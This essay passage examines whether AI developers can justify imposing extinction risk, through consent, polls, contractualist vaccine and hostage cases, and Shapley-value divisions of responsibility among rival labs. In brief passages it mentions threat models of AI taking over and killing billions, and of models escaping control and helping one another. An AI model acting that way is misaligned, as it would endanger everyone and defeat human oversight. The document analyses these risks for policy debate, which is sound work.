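The simplest way to justify a risk to someone is to get her agreement. Häggström compares Sam Altman of OpenAI to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge, and notes that the driver at least asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking. A user who accepts a company's terms of service can consent only for herself.

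Medicine requires informed consent from each patient, who can refuse. Extending this rule to AI would give everyone on Earth a veto. If one person in a million refused, there would be about 8,200 refusals, and a single refusal would be enough to block deployment. The same rule would have stopped most large projects in history. Hansson points out that we can't solve this problem by weakening the rule, because a procedure that "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" is no longer informed consent. Vetoes also conflict when both options are dangerous. A dying patient who hopes the next system will find a cure could veto the decision to hold it back.

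Compensation is a common substitute for consent, but nobody can compensate the dead. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* defends a principle that it is wrong to risk a harm that could be repaired in principle but is too large for anyone realistically to repair. Extinction can't be repaired even in principle, so it is hard to see how such a constraint could treat it more leniently. A developer could pay people in advance, for instance by giving everyone a share of its profits. This would make the exchange fairer, but anyone who would refuse the money at those odds still wouldn't have agreed to the risk.

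Häggström's alternative is collective consent through democratic elections, with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and well-informed voters. Normally a majority may not vote to endanger a minority, but here the majority would also be endangering itself, so it would have a strong reason to be careful. The harder problem is who gets to vote, because the United States has only about 4 percent of the world's population and no American election could give consent on behalf of everyone else.

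### Public opinion and government permission

Häggström wrote in August 2025 that neither the elections nor the informed voters existed. A year later, Americans were paying more attention. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll released in September, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Given four options for the pace of development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

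Other polls gave similar results. Bull (2026) reports in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent held this view in October. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI later that month. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a campaign group, found even more caution, with a majority saying that nobody should develop expert-level AI at all, or not until its makers had confirmed that they could control it.

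But most Americans don't reject the technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5 percent disagreed with the view that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits. The wording of a question also affects the answers. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the pollsters described the oversight.

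Voters can also hold a view without acting on it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June, in which 27 percent thought AI would probably cause human extinction but only 6 percent named AI among their top two issues. Public alarm grew after that, so the 6 percent figure may be out of date. Still, these results are far from collective consent to a several-percent risk of extinction, and the majorities who want companies to slow down seem closer to refusing it.

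Governments could give permission on the public's behalf. In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. But that same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, discusses these actions as a licensing system in practice.

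A government that could block a release and chooses not to has, in a sense, permitted it, but this is weak authorisation. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public couldn't tell what officials had checked or what risk they had accepted. Testing one model also doesn't establish that anyone has approved the total risk from a long series of them. And 65 percent of Americans surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

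### Complaints about risks

Contractualists ask what each person could reasonably object to, so they need neither a veto nor a vote. T. M. Scanlon set out the theory in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). On this theory, as Rüger explains in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018), an act is right if it follows a principle that no single individual could reasonably reject. People may object only on their own behalf, so small complaints from many people don't add up to a large one. If we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of people a mild headache, we should save Ann. By the same reasoning, a developer couldn't justify causing a death by adding up the minutes that a billion users save on their email.

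The theory is harder to apply when nobody knows who will come to harm. As the legal scholar Barbara Fried observed, this is almost always our situation, since even a gun pointed at someone's head might misfire. Johann Frick, a philosopher who developed one of the main answers, imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless we vaccinate them. Vaccine 1 saves them all but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs. Vaccine 2 gives each child, independently of the others, a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying.

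An ex ante contractualist considers each child's prospects before the choice, so a complaint about a small chance of death is only a small fraction as strong as a complaint about certain death. Rüger gives a healthy life a value of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0. For each child, the expected values are:

Vaccine 1: 8

Vaccine 2: 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99

Vaccine 2 is better for every child, and Frick thinks we should choose it. Whatever happened, we could tell each family that we had done what was best for their child given the information we had.

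An ex post contractualist also decides in advance, but she considers the complaints people would have once the results were known. Vaccine 2 will kill about a thousand children, and it is practically certain to kill at least one. That child's complaint would be stronger than any complaint about a paralysed leg, so the ex post contractualist chooses vaccine 1. Scanlon first took the ex post approach but later changed his position and credited Frick's work.

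Rüger objects that Frick's approach makes too much of our ignorance. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box with weak glass, the person inside dies. If he shoots at the other 25, the glass stops the bullets but permanently disfigures the hostages, which lowers the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, any contractualist would tell you to save her. But suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in which. Each hostage's expected value is then:

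Shooting at the weak box: 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

Shooting at the other 25: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

On the ex ante view, you should now let the person in the weak box die, even though only what you can see has changed. Similarly, a developer that knew its system would kill somebody would find deploying it easier to justify if it did not know who would die.

### When everyone lives or everyone dies

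The vaccine example depends on the children's results being independent. Suppose instead that vaccine 2 works for all of them or for none, still with a 99.9 percent chance of working. Each child's prospects are the same as before, and the expected number of deaths is still 1,000. The ex ante contractualist has no reason to change her answer. But it is no longer practically certain that some child will die, since there is a 99.9 percent chance that none will.

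An ex post contractualist now has to decide whether to weigh the full loss of a child's life or discount it by its improbability. If she never discounts, she faces the paralysis problem again. Curran (2022), in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, gives the example of a new flight path that creates a small risk of a plane crashing on an island and killing someone. If the death counted in full, it would outweigh any passenger's convenience, so nobody could fly. Curran therefore discounts complaints on the ex post view too.

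With that discount, the complaint against the all-or-none vaccine is the difference between life with a paralysed leg and death, multiplied by the chance of death, or 8 × 0.001 = 0.008. The complaint against vaccine 1 is about 2, for losing the use of a leg. The ex post contractualist now chooses vaccine 2 too. Making all the children live or die together has made vaccine 2 easier to justify, although its worst realistic outcome is now a million deaths instead of about a thousand. Most people would find this hard to accept, and would consider a risk to a whole population at least as serious as separate risks with the same expected deaths.

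In Curran's main example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay to save ten patients from certain death or fund research on AI security. A hundred million people face a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. This would save 50 lives in expectation, but the research will almost certainly save nobody, and each of the hundred million has only a minute complaint if Arthur doesn't fund it. Curran argues that people who object to adding up small complaints have to favour the patients, whether they reason ex ante or ex post. She leaves open whether this counts against the research or against their objection to adding up complaints.

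Arthur is deciding whether to prevent a risk, while a developer would be creating one, which most people consider worse than failing to prevent one. The risk in Curran's case is also tiny, and her test shows why this matters. Harry sees a child choking across a road and would run a very small risk of death by crossing to help. He ought to cross, so a complaint about a tiny risk isn't serious enough to weigh against a complaint about near-certain death. But if Harry had a 5 percent chance of dying by crossing, most people would say that he could refuse. By the same test, a 5 percent risk of death is serious enough to weigh against another person's life. Some contractualists allow complaints of comparable seriousness to be added together, and they could then count the complaints of everyone whom an AI system exposes to a 5 percent risk of death.

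### The old and the young

So far each option has affected everyone in the same way, but an AI system that advances medicine would help some people much more than others. Suppose, using invented figures, that a new system adds 5 percentage points to everyone's risk of dying in the next ten years, because it might kill us all. Its medical discoveries cut the risk of death from other causes by 20 points for an 80-year-old and by half a point for a 20-year-old.

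| | 80-year-old | 20-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year risk of death without the system | 60% | 1% |
| Reduction from better medicine | 20 points | 0.5 points |
| Added risk of catastrophe | 5 points | 5 points |
| Ten-year risk of death with the system | 45% | 5.5% |
| Net benefit | +15 points | −4.5 points |

The developer can tell the 80-year-old that the release was in his interest, but not the 20-year-old, whose risk of dying has risen more than fivefold. Even if medical advances from the system eliminated every other cause of death, the release would not lower the ten-year risk of dying for anyone whose risk was already below 5 percent, a group that includes most people under 45 in rich countries.

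When no option is best for everyone, Frick compares the strongest individual claims. In one example, we can rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on lowering the risk of a fatal accident for each of 100 other miners from 3 percent to 1 percent. The safety work would save two lives in expectation, but Frick would rescue Jones, because none of the others has as much at stake. He admits that the theory goes too far if there are 1,000 other miners and the safety work would save 20 lives in expectation, and that we then need other moral principles as well.

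Frick's comparison seems to favour releasing the invented system, since the old man stands to lose 15 points without it and the young woman only 4.5 points with it. But points of risk are a poor measure of what each could lose. If he has about 9 years left and she has about 60, his 15 points amount to roughly 1.4 years of life and her 4.5 points to about 2.7. Measured in years, her claim is twice as strong as his. She could add that the company would be putting her in danger by releasing the system, while withholding it would only leave him without a new treatment.

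The ex post approach favours the old man more strongly. If the company holds the system back, some old people whom the system would have saved will almost certainly die, so their complaints have nearly full weight. If the company releases it, everyone has a complaint about dying, but each complaint has only 5 percent of full weight. A contractualist who looks only at the strongest complaint would release the system.

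If complaints about a 5 percent risk are serious enough to be added together, the answer changes again. A 5 percent risk to 8.2 billion people means 410 million expected deaths. About 620 million people would die in ten years at the present rate, so the system would have to prevent about two thirds of those deaths to break even. In the table it prevents a third of deaths among the old and half among the young, which isn't enough if the figures for other ages fall in between.

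I think the young woman's best argument is that the company might have a safer option. Suppose a restricted version of the system would give the old man 15 of his 20 points and still give her the half-point, while adding only 1 point of catastrophic risk. He would gain a net 14 points, and she would lose a net half-point. Full release would leave him 1 point better off than the restricted version and leave her 4 points worse off.

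The 20-year-old would also benefit from better medicine when she is 80, which the ten-year figures leave out. But she can wait decades for it, so, as in Bostrom's model, a delay that made the system safer would suit her better than it would suit the old man. Younger Americans appear to be warier of AI, though they may be thinking more of their jobs than of their life expectancy. Semafor reports polling by Bentley University and Gallup in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, compared with nearly four in ten of all adults.

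### People who don't exist yet

Children born in the next few years will share the risk without having had any say in it. Their position is like the 20-year-old's, but they have even more years to lose. People who would be born much later are harder to fit into contractualism. If an AI system causes extinction, they will never exist, so nobody will have a complaint. If it doesn't, they may owe their existence to the release, because a large change in the world affects who meets whom and which children they have. Parfit called the second difficulty the non-identity problem.

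Curran sets that problem aside and argues that future people's complaints would usually be too weak to matter even if they counted fully, because our actions change each person's prospects so little. That is plausible for Arthur's donation, but if we owe possible people anything at all, it doesn't hold for a release with a 5 percent chance of preventing all future people from existing.

We also don't know how much risk future people would want us to take. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses the proposal that we should defer to other people's attitudes to risk where we know them and otherwise be cautious. This counts against gambling with the lives of people alive today. But some philosophers have concluded that being cautious on behalf of future people makes preventing extinction less important, because a long human future could also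 go very badly.

Scanlon meant contractualism to cover only what we owe to each other. Someone can think that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss without believing that it would wrong people who were never born. Even if a developer could justify its release to everyone now alive, it would still have to answer for the chance that the release would prevent future generations from existing.

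## How much of the total risk belongs to each developer

In most of the examples so far, one company decides whether to endanger everyone. Frontier AI is closer to the reservoir with four chemical plants on its bank, where any owner can point out that the water would still be in danger if he shut down his plant. We need a way to divide the total risk to determine how much each developer is responsible for. The obvious methods can produce different results, even on whether a developer makes the world safer or more dangerous.

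### Three measures of a share

Take three invented companies, Ash, Birch and Cedar, that each release one system. Ash's system has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, Birch's 2 percent and Cedar's 5 percent. The chances are independent, so learning that one system is deadly would tell us nothing about the others. Humanity survives only if all three systems are safe, so the total risk is:

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.0783, or 7.83 percent

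The simplest measure of a company's share is its own-system risk, the chance that its own system causes the catastrophe. These risks are 1, 2 and 5 percent. They add up to 8 percent, slightly more than the total risk, because there is a small chance that more than one system is deadly, and adding the risks counts that chance more than once.

Another measure is a developer's counterfactual effect, which is the total risk with the developer in the field minus the total risk without it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, defines it for good outcomes as the value of the world minus its value without the agent. Without Cedar, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.98, or 2.98 percent, so Cedar's counterfactual effect is 4.85 percentage points. Birch's is 1.88 and Ash's is 0.93. These add up to 7.66, which is 0.17 points less than the total risk. The difference is the chance that two or more systems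 are deadly, in which case removing any one company would save nobody.

The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the gains from a joint venture, leaves nothing over. We imagine the companies entering the field one at a time and note how much each raises the risk when it enters. We then do this for every possible order of entry and take the average:

| Order of entry | Added by Ash | Added by Birch | Added by Cedar | Total |
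|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash, Birch, Cedar | 1.00 | 1.98 | 4.85 | 7.83 |
| Ash, Cedar, Birch | 1.00 | 1.88 | 4.95 | 7.83 |
| Birch, Ash, Cedar | 0.98 | 2.00 | 4.85 | 7.83 |
| Birch, Cedar, Ash | 0.93 | 2.00 | 4.90 | 7.83 |
| Cedar, Ash, Birch | 0.95 | 1.88 | 5.00 | 7.83 |
| Cedar, Birch, Ash | 0.93 | 1.90 | 5.00 | 7.83 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.97 | 1.94 | 4.93 | 7.83 |

In general, if *R*(*S*) is the total risk when only the developers in the group *S* are active, and *S* is the group already in the field when developer *i* enters, the Shapley value for *n* developers is:

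φᵢ = (1/*n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of [*R*(*S* with *i*) − *R*(*S*)]

EA Forum's *Shapley values* lists the properties that make this method attractive. The shares add up to the total, companies that contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares don't depend on who came first. Several computer science papers, including *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), also use Shapley values to divide responsibility among interacting agents.

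### When removing one developer changes little

With risks this small, it hardly matters which measure we use. It matters a great deal when the risks are large. A reader's comment on the blog post *marginal risk is bs* describes three developers, each with an independent 80 percent chance of building a superintelligence that could kill everyone. Whichever gets there first decides the outcome, and has only a 10 percent chance of having aligned its system well enough. The total risk is:

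(1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 0.8928, or 89.28 percent

The risk of extinction is 89.28 percent with all three developers and would still be 86.4 percent with only two. Each developer could therefore truthfully say that it raises the risk by less than 3 points, but these three counterfactual effects of 2.88 points add up to less than a tenth of the total. The Shapley value instead averages a developer's contribution over every order in which the three could enter. The first to enter adds 72 points, the second 14.4 and the third 2.88, so each developer's share is 29.76 points.

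The same thing happens with small risks if they have a common source. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar all align their systems by the same method, and there is a 2 percent chance that the method has a fatal flaw. The total risk is 2 percent whether one of them releases a system or all three do. Each company's counterfactual effect is zero, since the other two would expose everyone to the same flaw without it, but its Shapley value is two thirds of a percentage point. Real developers probably fall between this case and full independence, because they use similar techniques but test and deploy their systems differently.

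Courts have faced this problem before. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer. Avoiding exposure at just one of the mines would not have prevented the cancer. Liability usually requires that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, but some legal systems would drop that test here and hold all five mines liable.

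*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) describes another method, by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a given agent. If that number is *k*, the agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(*k* + 1). Any one mine's conduct would matter only if three of the other four had protected the worker, so each mine's degree is one quarter. The five degrees add up to more than one, so they can't be shares of a whole, whereas the Shapley value gives each mine one fifth.

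The Shapley value also has a weakness, because it depends on whom we count. Suppose Ash, Birch and Cedar all need chips from one supplier. If we add the supplier to the list, its Shapley value is 1.5 of the 2 points of risk, and each developer's falls from two thirds of a point to one sixth, even though only the list has changed. A developer that wanted a smaller share could also name its investors, its customers and the government, and some of them might deserve a place on the list. Shapley values are therefore more useful for comparing developers than for saying how much blame any of them deserves.

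### A race that one developer wins

In some forecasts, the first company to build a superintelligence settles what happens to everyone, and later systems hardly matter. Suppose two developers, A and B, are in such a race. A wins with a probability of 40 percent, and its system would then carry a 10 percent risk of extinction. Otherwise B wins, with a 20 percent risk. The total is:

0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 16 percent

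Without A, B would be certain to win and the total risk would be 20 percent. The risk from A's own system is 4 points, so A could be the company that kills everyone. But A's presence lowers the total to 16 percent, so its counterfactual effect is −4 points.

This assumes that B takes just as much care with a rival as without one. If A's presence speeds up the race, both developers have less time for safety work. Suppose the risks rise to 14 percent for A's system and 26 percent for B's:

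0.4 × 14 + 0.6 × 26 = 21.2 percent

Now A makes things worse, though its system is still much safer than B's.

| | A doesn't affect the pace | A speeds up the race |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk with A | 16% | 21.2% |
| Total risk without A | 20% | 20% |
| A's own-system risk | 4 points | 5.6 points |
| A's counterfactual effect | −4 points | +1.2 points |
| A's Shapley value | 3 points | 5.6 points |

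The Shapley values rest on the assumption that A would carry a 10 percent risk if it were the only developer. In the slower race, A's value is 3 points, the average of the 10 points it adds when it enters first and the 4 points it takes away when it enters second. The value is positive because in half of the entry orders, A is compared with a world in which nobody is building such a system. That comparison is worth making if stopping everyone is a real possibility. But if A's board quit the slower race because of its positive Shapley value, the total risk would rise.

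A developer that defends itself by saying it is safer than its rivals is therefore ignoring its effect on their risk. In the example, once A's own risk has risen to 14 percent, A's presence does harm if it pushes B's risk above 24 percent. If A kept its own risk at 10 percent, the threshold for B would be about 27 percent.

It's also hard to know what would happen without A. A's engineers might join B and make it more careful, or they might start another company. Governments might find one developer easier to restrain than two. If A's absence gave governments a one-in-four chance of stopping B altogether, the risk without A would be 15 percent, and A's presence would be harmful even in the slower race.

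### The pressure that developers put on one another

Whether A raises or lowers the total risk depends heavily on how rivals respond. The evidence on their responses is thin so far, though most of it supports the same conclusion.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a two-player race in which risky moves brought faster progress but added to the danger facing the player who made them. The experiment varied the maximum danger across three treatments to test whether unsafe play came from a player's taste for risk, the level of danger or the state of the race. As the title indicates, falling behind drove unsafe play. If companies behave similarly, a careful developer that pulls ahead may make its rivals less careful. But the players risked only their own position. People might be more cautious if a mistake would kill everyone, or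 less cautious if they expected someone else to make it anyway.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they develop AGI, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. In this theoretical model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it in total into speed, and the risk of doom when AGI arrives rises. This would count against a new entrant even if it were as careful as the other firms. The model doesn't settle whether a much more careful entrant would also raise the risk, and the fixed pool is a strong assumption for an industry that has kept attracting more money.

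States may respond to one another in the same way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it may never gain the advantage it hoped for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind, and compares several powers doing this to a global game of Russian roulette. If two powers each ran an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 percent.

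Founders have often started AI companies to correct how others were developing AI, but a founder's intention to make the field safer is weak evidence that the company does so. Elon Musk started xAI to build what he called a "maximum truth-seeking AI", and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that he presented it as a necessary answer to the faults of OpenAI and Google. In July 2026, xAI came seventh of nine companies in a comparison of safety practices.

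### Other differences between developers

For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3. Anthropic scored 2.66 out of 4, xAI 0.65, DeepSeek 0.47 and Mistral 0.33, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. No company got higher than a C− on existential safety, which covers preparations for catastrophes like extinction.

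The scores are the best recent comparison of how much effort developers put into safety, but they aren't probabilities. Anthropic's score is eight times Mistral's, but that doesn't mean Mistral's models are eight times as likely to kill everyone. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* points out that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves. They mix technical work with things like governance and openness. The companies' own safety policies are also hard to compare. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that they differ in where they set their danger thresholds, how often they test, how much margin they leave and what they promise to do if a model crosses a threshold. One company might promise to delete the model, and another only to pause its development.

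Outsiders also know much more about some companies than others. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, but according to the index, DeepSeek and Mistral have published no safety framework, so any estimate of their shares of the risk would be largely guesswork.

A developer's share of the risk depends as much on its lead in capability as on its safety effort. A careful company far ahead of the others may be the most likely to cause extinction, while one with poor safeguards may add little to the risk if its model is well behind the frontier. If A's chance of winning the slower race rose from 40 to 60 percent, the risk from its own system would rise from 4 percentage points to 6, but the total risk would fall from 16 percent to 14. A leader also has more room to slow down without being overtaken, and we should judge it partly on whether it does.

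Poor security against theft can undo much of the benefit of a careful developer. Suppose that thieves have a 10 percent chance of stealing A's system if it wins, and that half of these thefts would lead to a catastrophe that wouldn't otherwise have happened. The risk if A wins rises from 10 percent to 15, and the total in the slower race rises from 16 percent to 18, which cancels half of A's improvement. The thieves would deserve most of the blame, but A would still have to answer for a theft it could have foreseen. None of the index's six categories is devoted to this kind of security, so readers may learn little about it from the grades.

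Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can then download the model, remove its safeguards and run it, and the developer can't take it back. Publishing the weights lets outside researchers study the model and means customers don't depend on one supplier, but the developer's share of the risk then includes what strangers do with the model years later. Open weights also affect how other companies judge themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft for assessing its models partly by what they add to the open-weight models already available, because this makes Microsoft's judgement depend on how much risk other companies were willing to take.

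### An estimate from 2024

Few people have tried to quantify one developer's share. One attempt appeared in an online discussion of *The Checklist* (2024), an essay by the head of a technical safety group at Anthropic about what success in AI safety would involve. A commenter suspected that Anthropic was responsible, in expectation, for more than a million deaths of people then alive. Asked how, the commenter said most of the deaths would come from Anthropic building AI that killed billions while taking over, from thieves using its secrets to build such AI, or from stolen models leading to huge wars.

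The comment included no calculation to support its figure of a million expected deaths, and both the company and its models have changed a great deal since. But the figure is less extreme than it sounds. With 8.2 billion people alive, a million expected deaths equals a 1-in-8,200 chance of extinction. If the total risk were 10 percent, there would be 820 million expected deaths, and Anthropic's share would exceed a million unless it were responsible for less than about 1/820 of the risk. Anyone who accepts a total risk of that size and thinks Anthropic is one of a handful of leading developers should find the figure low.

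The comment counts deaths that Anthropic's systems or secrets would cause, without subtracting those the company might prevent by being safer than its replacement, so it is closer to an own-system risk than to a counterfactual effect. In the slower race, A's own-system risk of 4 percentage points comes to 328 million expected deaths, but A's presence also reduces the total by 328 million. Two people may therefore agree on every fact even if one calls A responsible for hundreds of millions of expected deaths and the other says A saves as many. Whether a favourable counterfactual effect would justify A's actions is a separate question.

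### Shared danger and private profits

Everyone on Earth, including the companies' own staff, faces the full 7.83 percent risk from Ash, Birch and Cedar, but the profits are not shared as widely. Cedar's owners keep what it earns after taxes, and other people benefit only through those taxes or as customers who use the product.

The developers' own exposure gives them some reason to be careful, but not nearly enough, because almost all of the harm would fall on other people. Cedar's Shapley value of 4.93 percentage points comes to about 404 million expected deaths. If 5,000 people own or work for the company, only about 250 of those deaths would be among them.

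Having rivals weakens even this restraint. In the example of the shared flaw, the first company to release a system exposes its own owners to a 2 percent chance of death. The other two can then release theirs and profit without adding to their owners' danger. Similarly, in a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms race to AGI above a certain market size even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them, presumably because a firm that drops out can still be destroyed by a rival's system. So a company's decision to race doesn't show that its leaders think the technology is worth the risk, even to themselves.

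### How marginal risk can hide growth in the total

Developers increasingly judge a new model by its marginal risk, the difference its release makes compared with some baseline. This is often sensible, since nobody should blame a model for a danger that existed before it. The problem is the choice of baseline. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that developers compare their models with human performance, the world at an earlier date, their own previous model and competitors' models. They describe a "boiling frog" dynamic: if the baseline moves each time someone releases a more dangerous model, the total risk can keep rising while every company reports a small difference.

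Suppose four developers take turns releasing models, and each follows the rule that its model may be at most half a percentage point riskier than the riskiest one already available. The first model carries a 0.5 percent risk of extinction, the second 1 percent and the third 1.5 percent. By the time each company has released three models, the latest carries a 6 percent risk, though every release followed the rule. The total risk is 6 percent if all the risks come from one underlying flaw, so that a deadly early model would mean the later ones were deadly too, and about 33 percent if the risks are independent. Häggström's warning about a long series of releases from one developer applies here too, and each of the four companies can also use the others' models as an excuse.

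A fixed baseline would show the growth in risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes between comparing a model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, and comparing it with the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers often don't make clear which baseline they are using. If the twelfth model's risk is independent of the others', its marginal risk measured against a world without AI would be at least 6 points, which is not small.

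Williams and colleagues report that by October 2025, at least six developers had policies that referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent measures, on the grounds that Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's policy required it to confirm the rival's conduct rigorously, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival. Meta's policy went furthest, because a model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would meet this test, for the same reason that no single asbestos mine made a difference.

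How much risk a second unsafe model adds depends on the danger. A terrorist who can already get help with a weapon from one model may gain little from a second, provided that he knows about the first, can easily switch to it and gains nothing by combining the two. Harm from bad medical advice, however, grows with the number of users. Williams and colleagues think a second model is even less likely to leave the total risk unchanged when the danger is loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1 percent chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 percent, and escaped models might also help each other. The argument that a second model adds little is therefore weakest for extinction, where developers most need it to be sound. Developers who rely on it also have to know how capable a rival's model is and how good its safeguards are, which they have difficulty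 establishing even for their own models.

The practice has since affected what companies promise. The AI Safety Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). According to the Future of Life Institute, some of them made pausing conditional on what competitors do. This condition is reasonable for a single company, since a pause that rivals ignore may achieve little. But if every leading company adopts it, each waits for the others to pause, and the least careful developer sets the standard for all of them.

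A limit on the risk itself, like the one for aircraft, avoids this. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. An operator can't justify exceeding that limit by showing that another plant is worse. A limit per plant still lets the total risk grow as operators build more plants, so somebody also has to keep count of them. Nobody has that job for frontier AI, and no developer could do it alone, because it would need its competitors' private evidence.

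## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A company that builds a dangerous AI system can argue in its defence that somebody else would build it anyway. This defence depends on the company's presence in the field either leaving the total risk unchanged (the weak form) or lowering it (the strong form), and the two forms need different evidence.

In the weak form, stopping would achieve nothing:

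1. If we don't build this system, a rival will soon build one that is just as dangerous.
2. So the risk to everyone is the same whether or not we build it.
3. An act that doesn't increase anyone's risk isn't wrong because of that risk.
4. So the risk doesn't make it wrong for us to build the system.

In the strong form, taking part makes people safer:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not we take part.
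2. We are more careful than the company that would otherwise get there first, or we can make our rivals more careful.
3. This lowers the total risk by more than we add to it, for instance by speeding up the race.
4. We may impose a risk on people if doing so lowers the total risk they face.
5. So we may take part.

Even the most careless developer can use the weak form. Sam Altman came close to it in 2019, when he said that "technology happens because it is possible". Häggström quotes this remark in an essay and finds the strong form in the founding of successive laboratories. DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar aim but distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that people there still "believe no one else will act responsibly",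 according to *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026).

This history is a problem for the strong form of the argument. If Anthropic's founders were right about OpenAI, then OpenAI's founders misjudged what their company would become, and Anthropic's founders could be misjudging theirs too.

Much depends on whether either form of the argument works. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, argues that benefits such as medical progress and economic growth don't currently justify the risk of any company developing superintelligence, because nobody knows enough about how to do it safely. He puts the probability that the technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks his claim probably holds even for someone who cares only about people alive today, since they would be better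 served by a delay of a few years to improve safety. In his view, the "only viable justifications" left appeal to the possibility that someone else will build superintelligence instead. Bostrom may not agree, because an immediate launch is the best option in some of his models.

### Whether stopping would make a difference

The weak form needs its first premise to be almost exactly true. Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe is 10 percent, and that a company's withdrawal has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of removing the danger. The expected number of lives saved is:

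0.001 × 0.10 × 8,200,000,000 = 820,000

The withdrawal has a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone, which is small but too large to reasonably ignore. A company that relies on the weak form of the argument therefore has to be nearly certain that its withdrawal would change nothing.

People who follow the industry closely disagree about whether someone else would build it anyway. In 2025 they argued about this on LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, in response to a criticism of Anthropic in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*. One commenter cited OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Many researchers had been experimenting with similar ideas, but other companies put vast resources into them only after OpenAI had shown that they worked. The commenter guessed that if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped, dangerous AI would arrive five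 to ten years later. Other developers have learned a lot since then, so the delay would probably be shorter now, but even one extra year could be valuable to safety researchers. Another commenter pointed out that breakthroughs often come from a few people working in an unpopular direction, who may be hard to replace.

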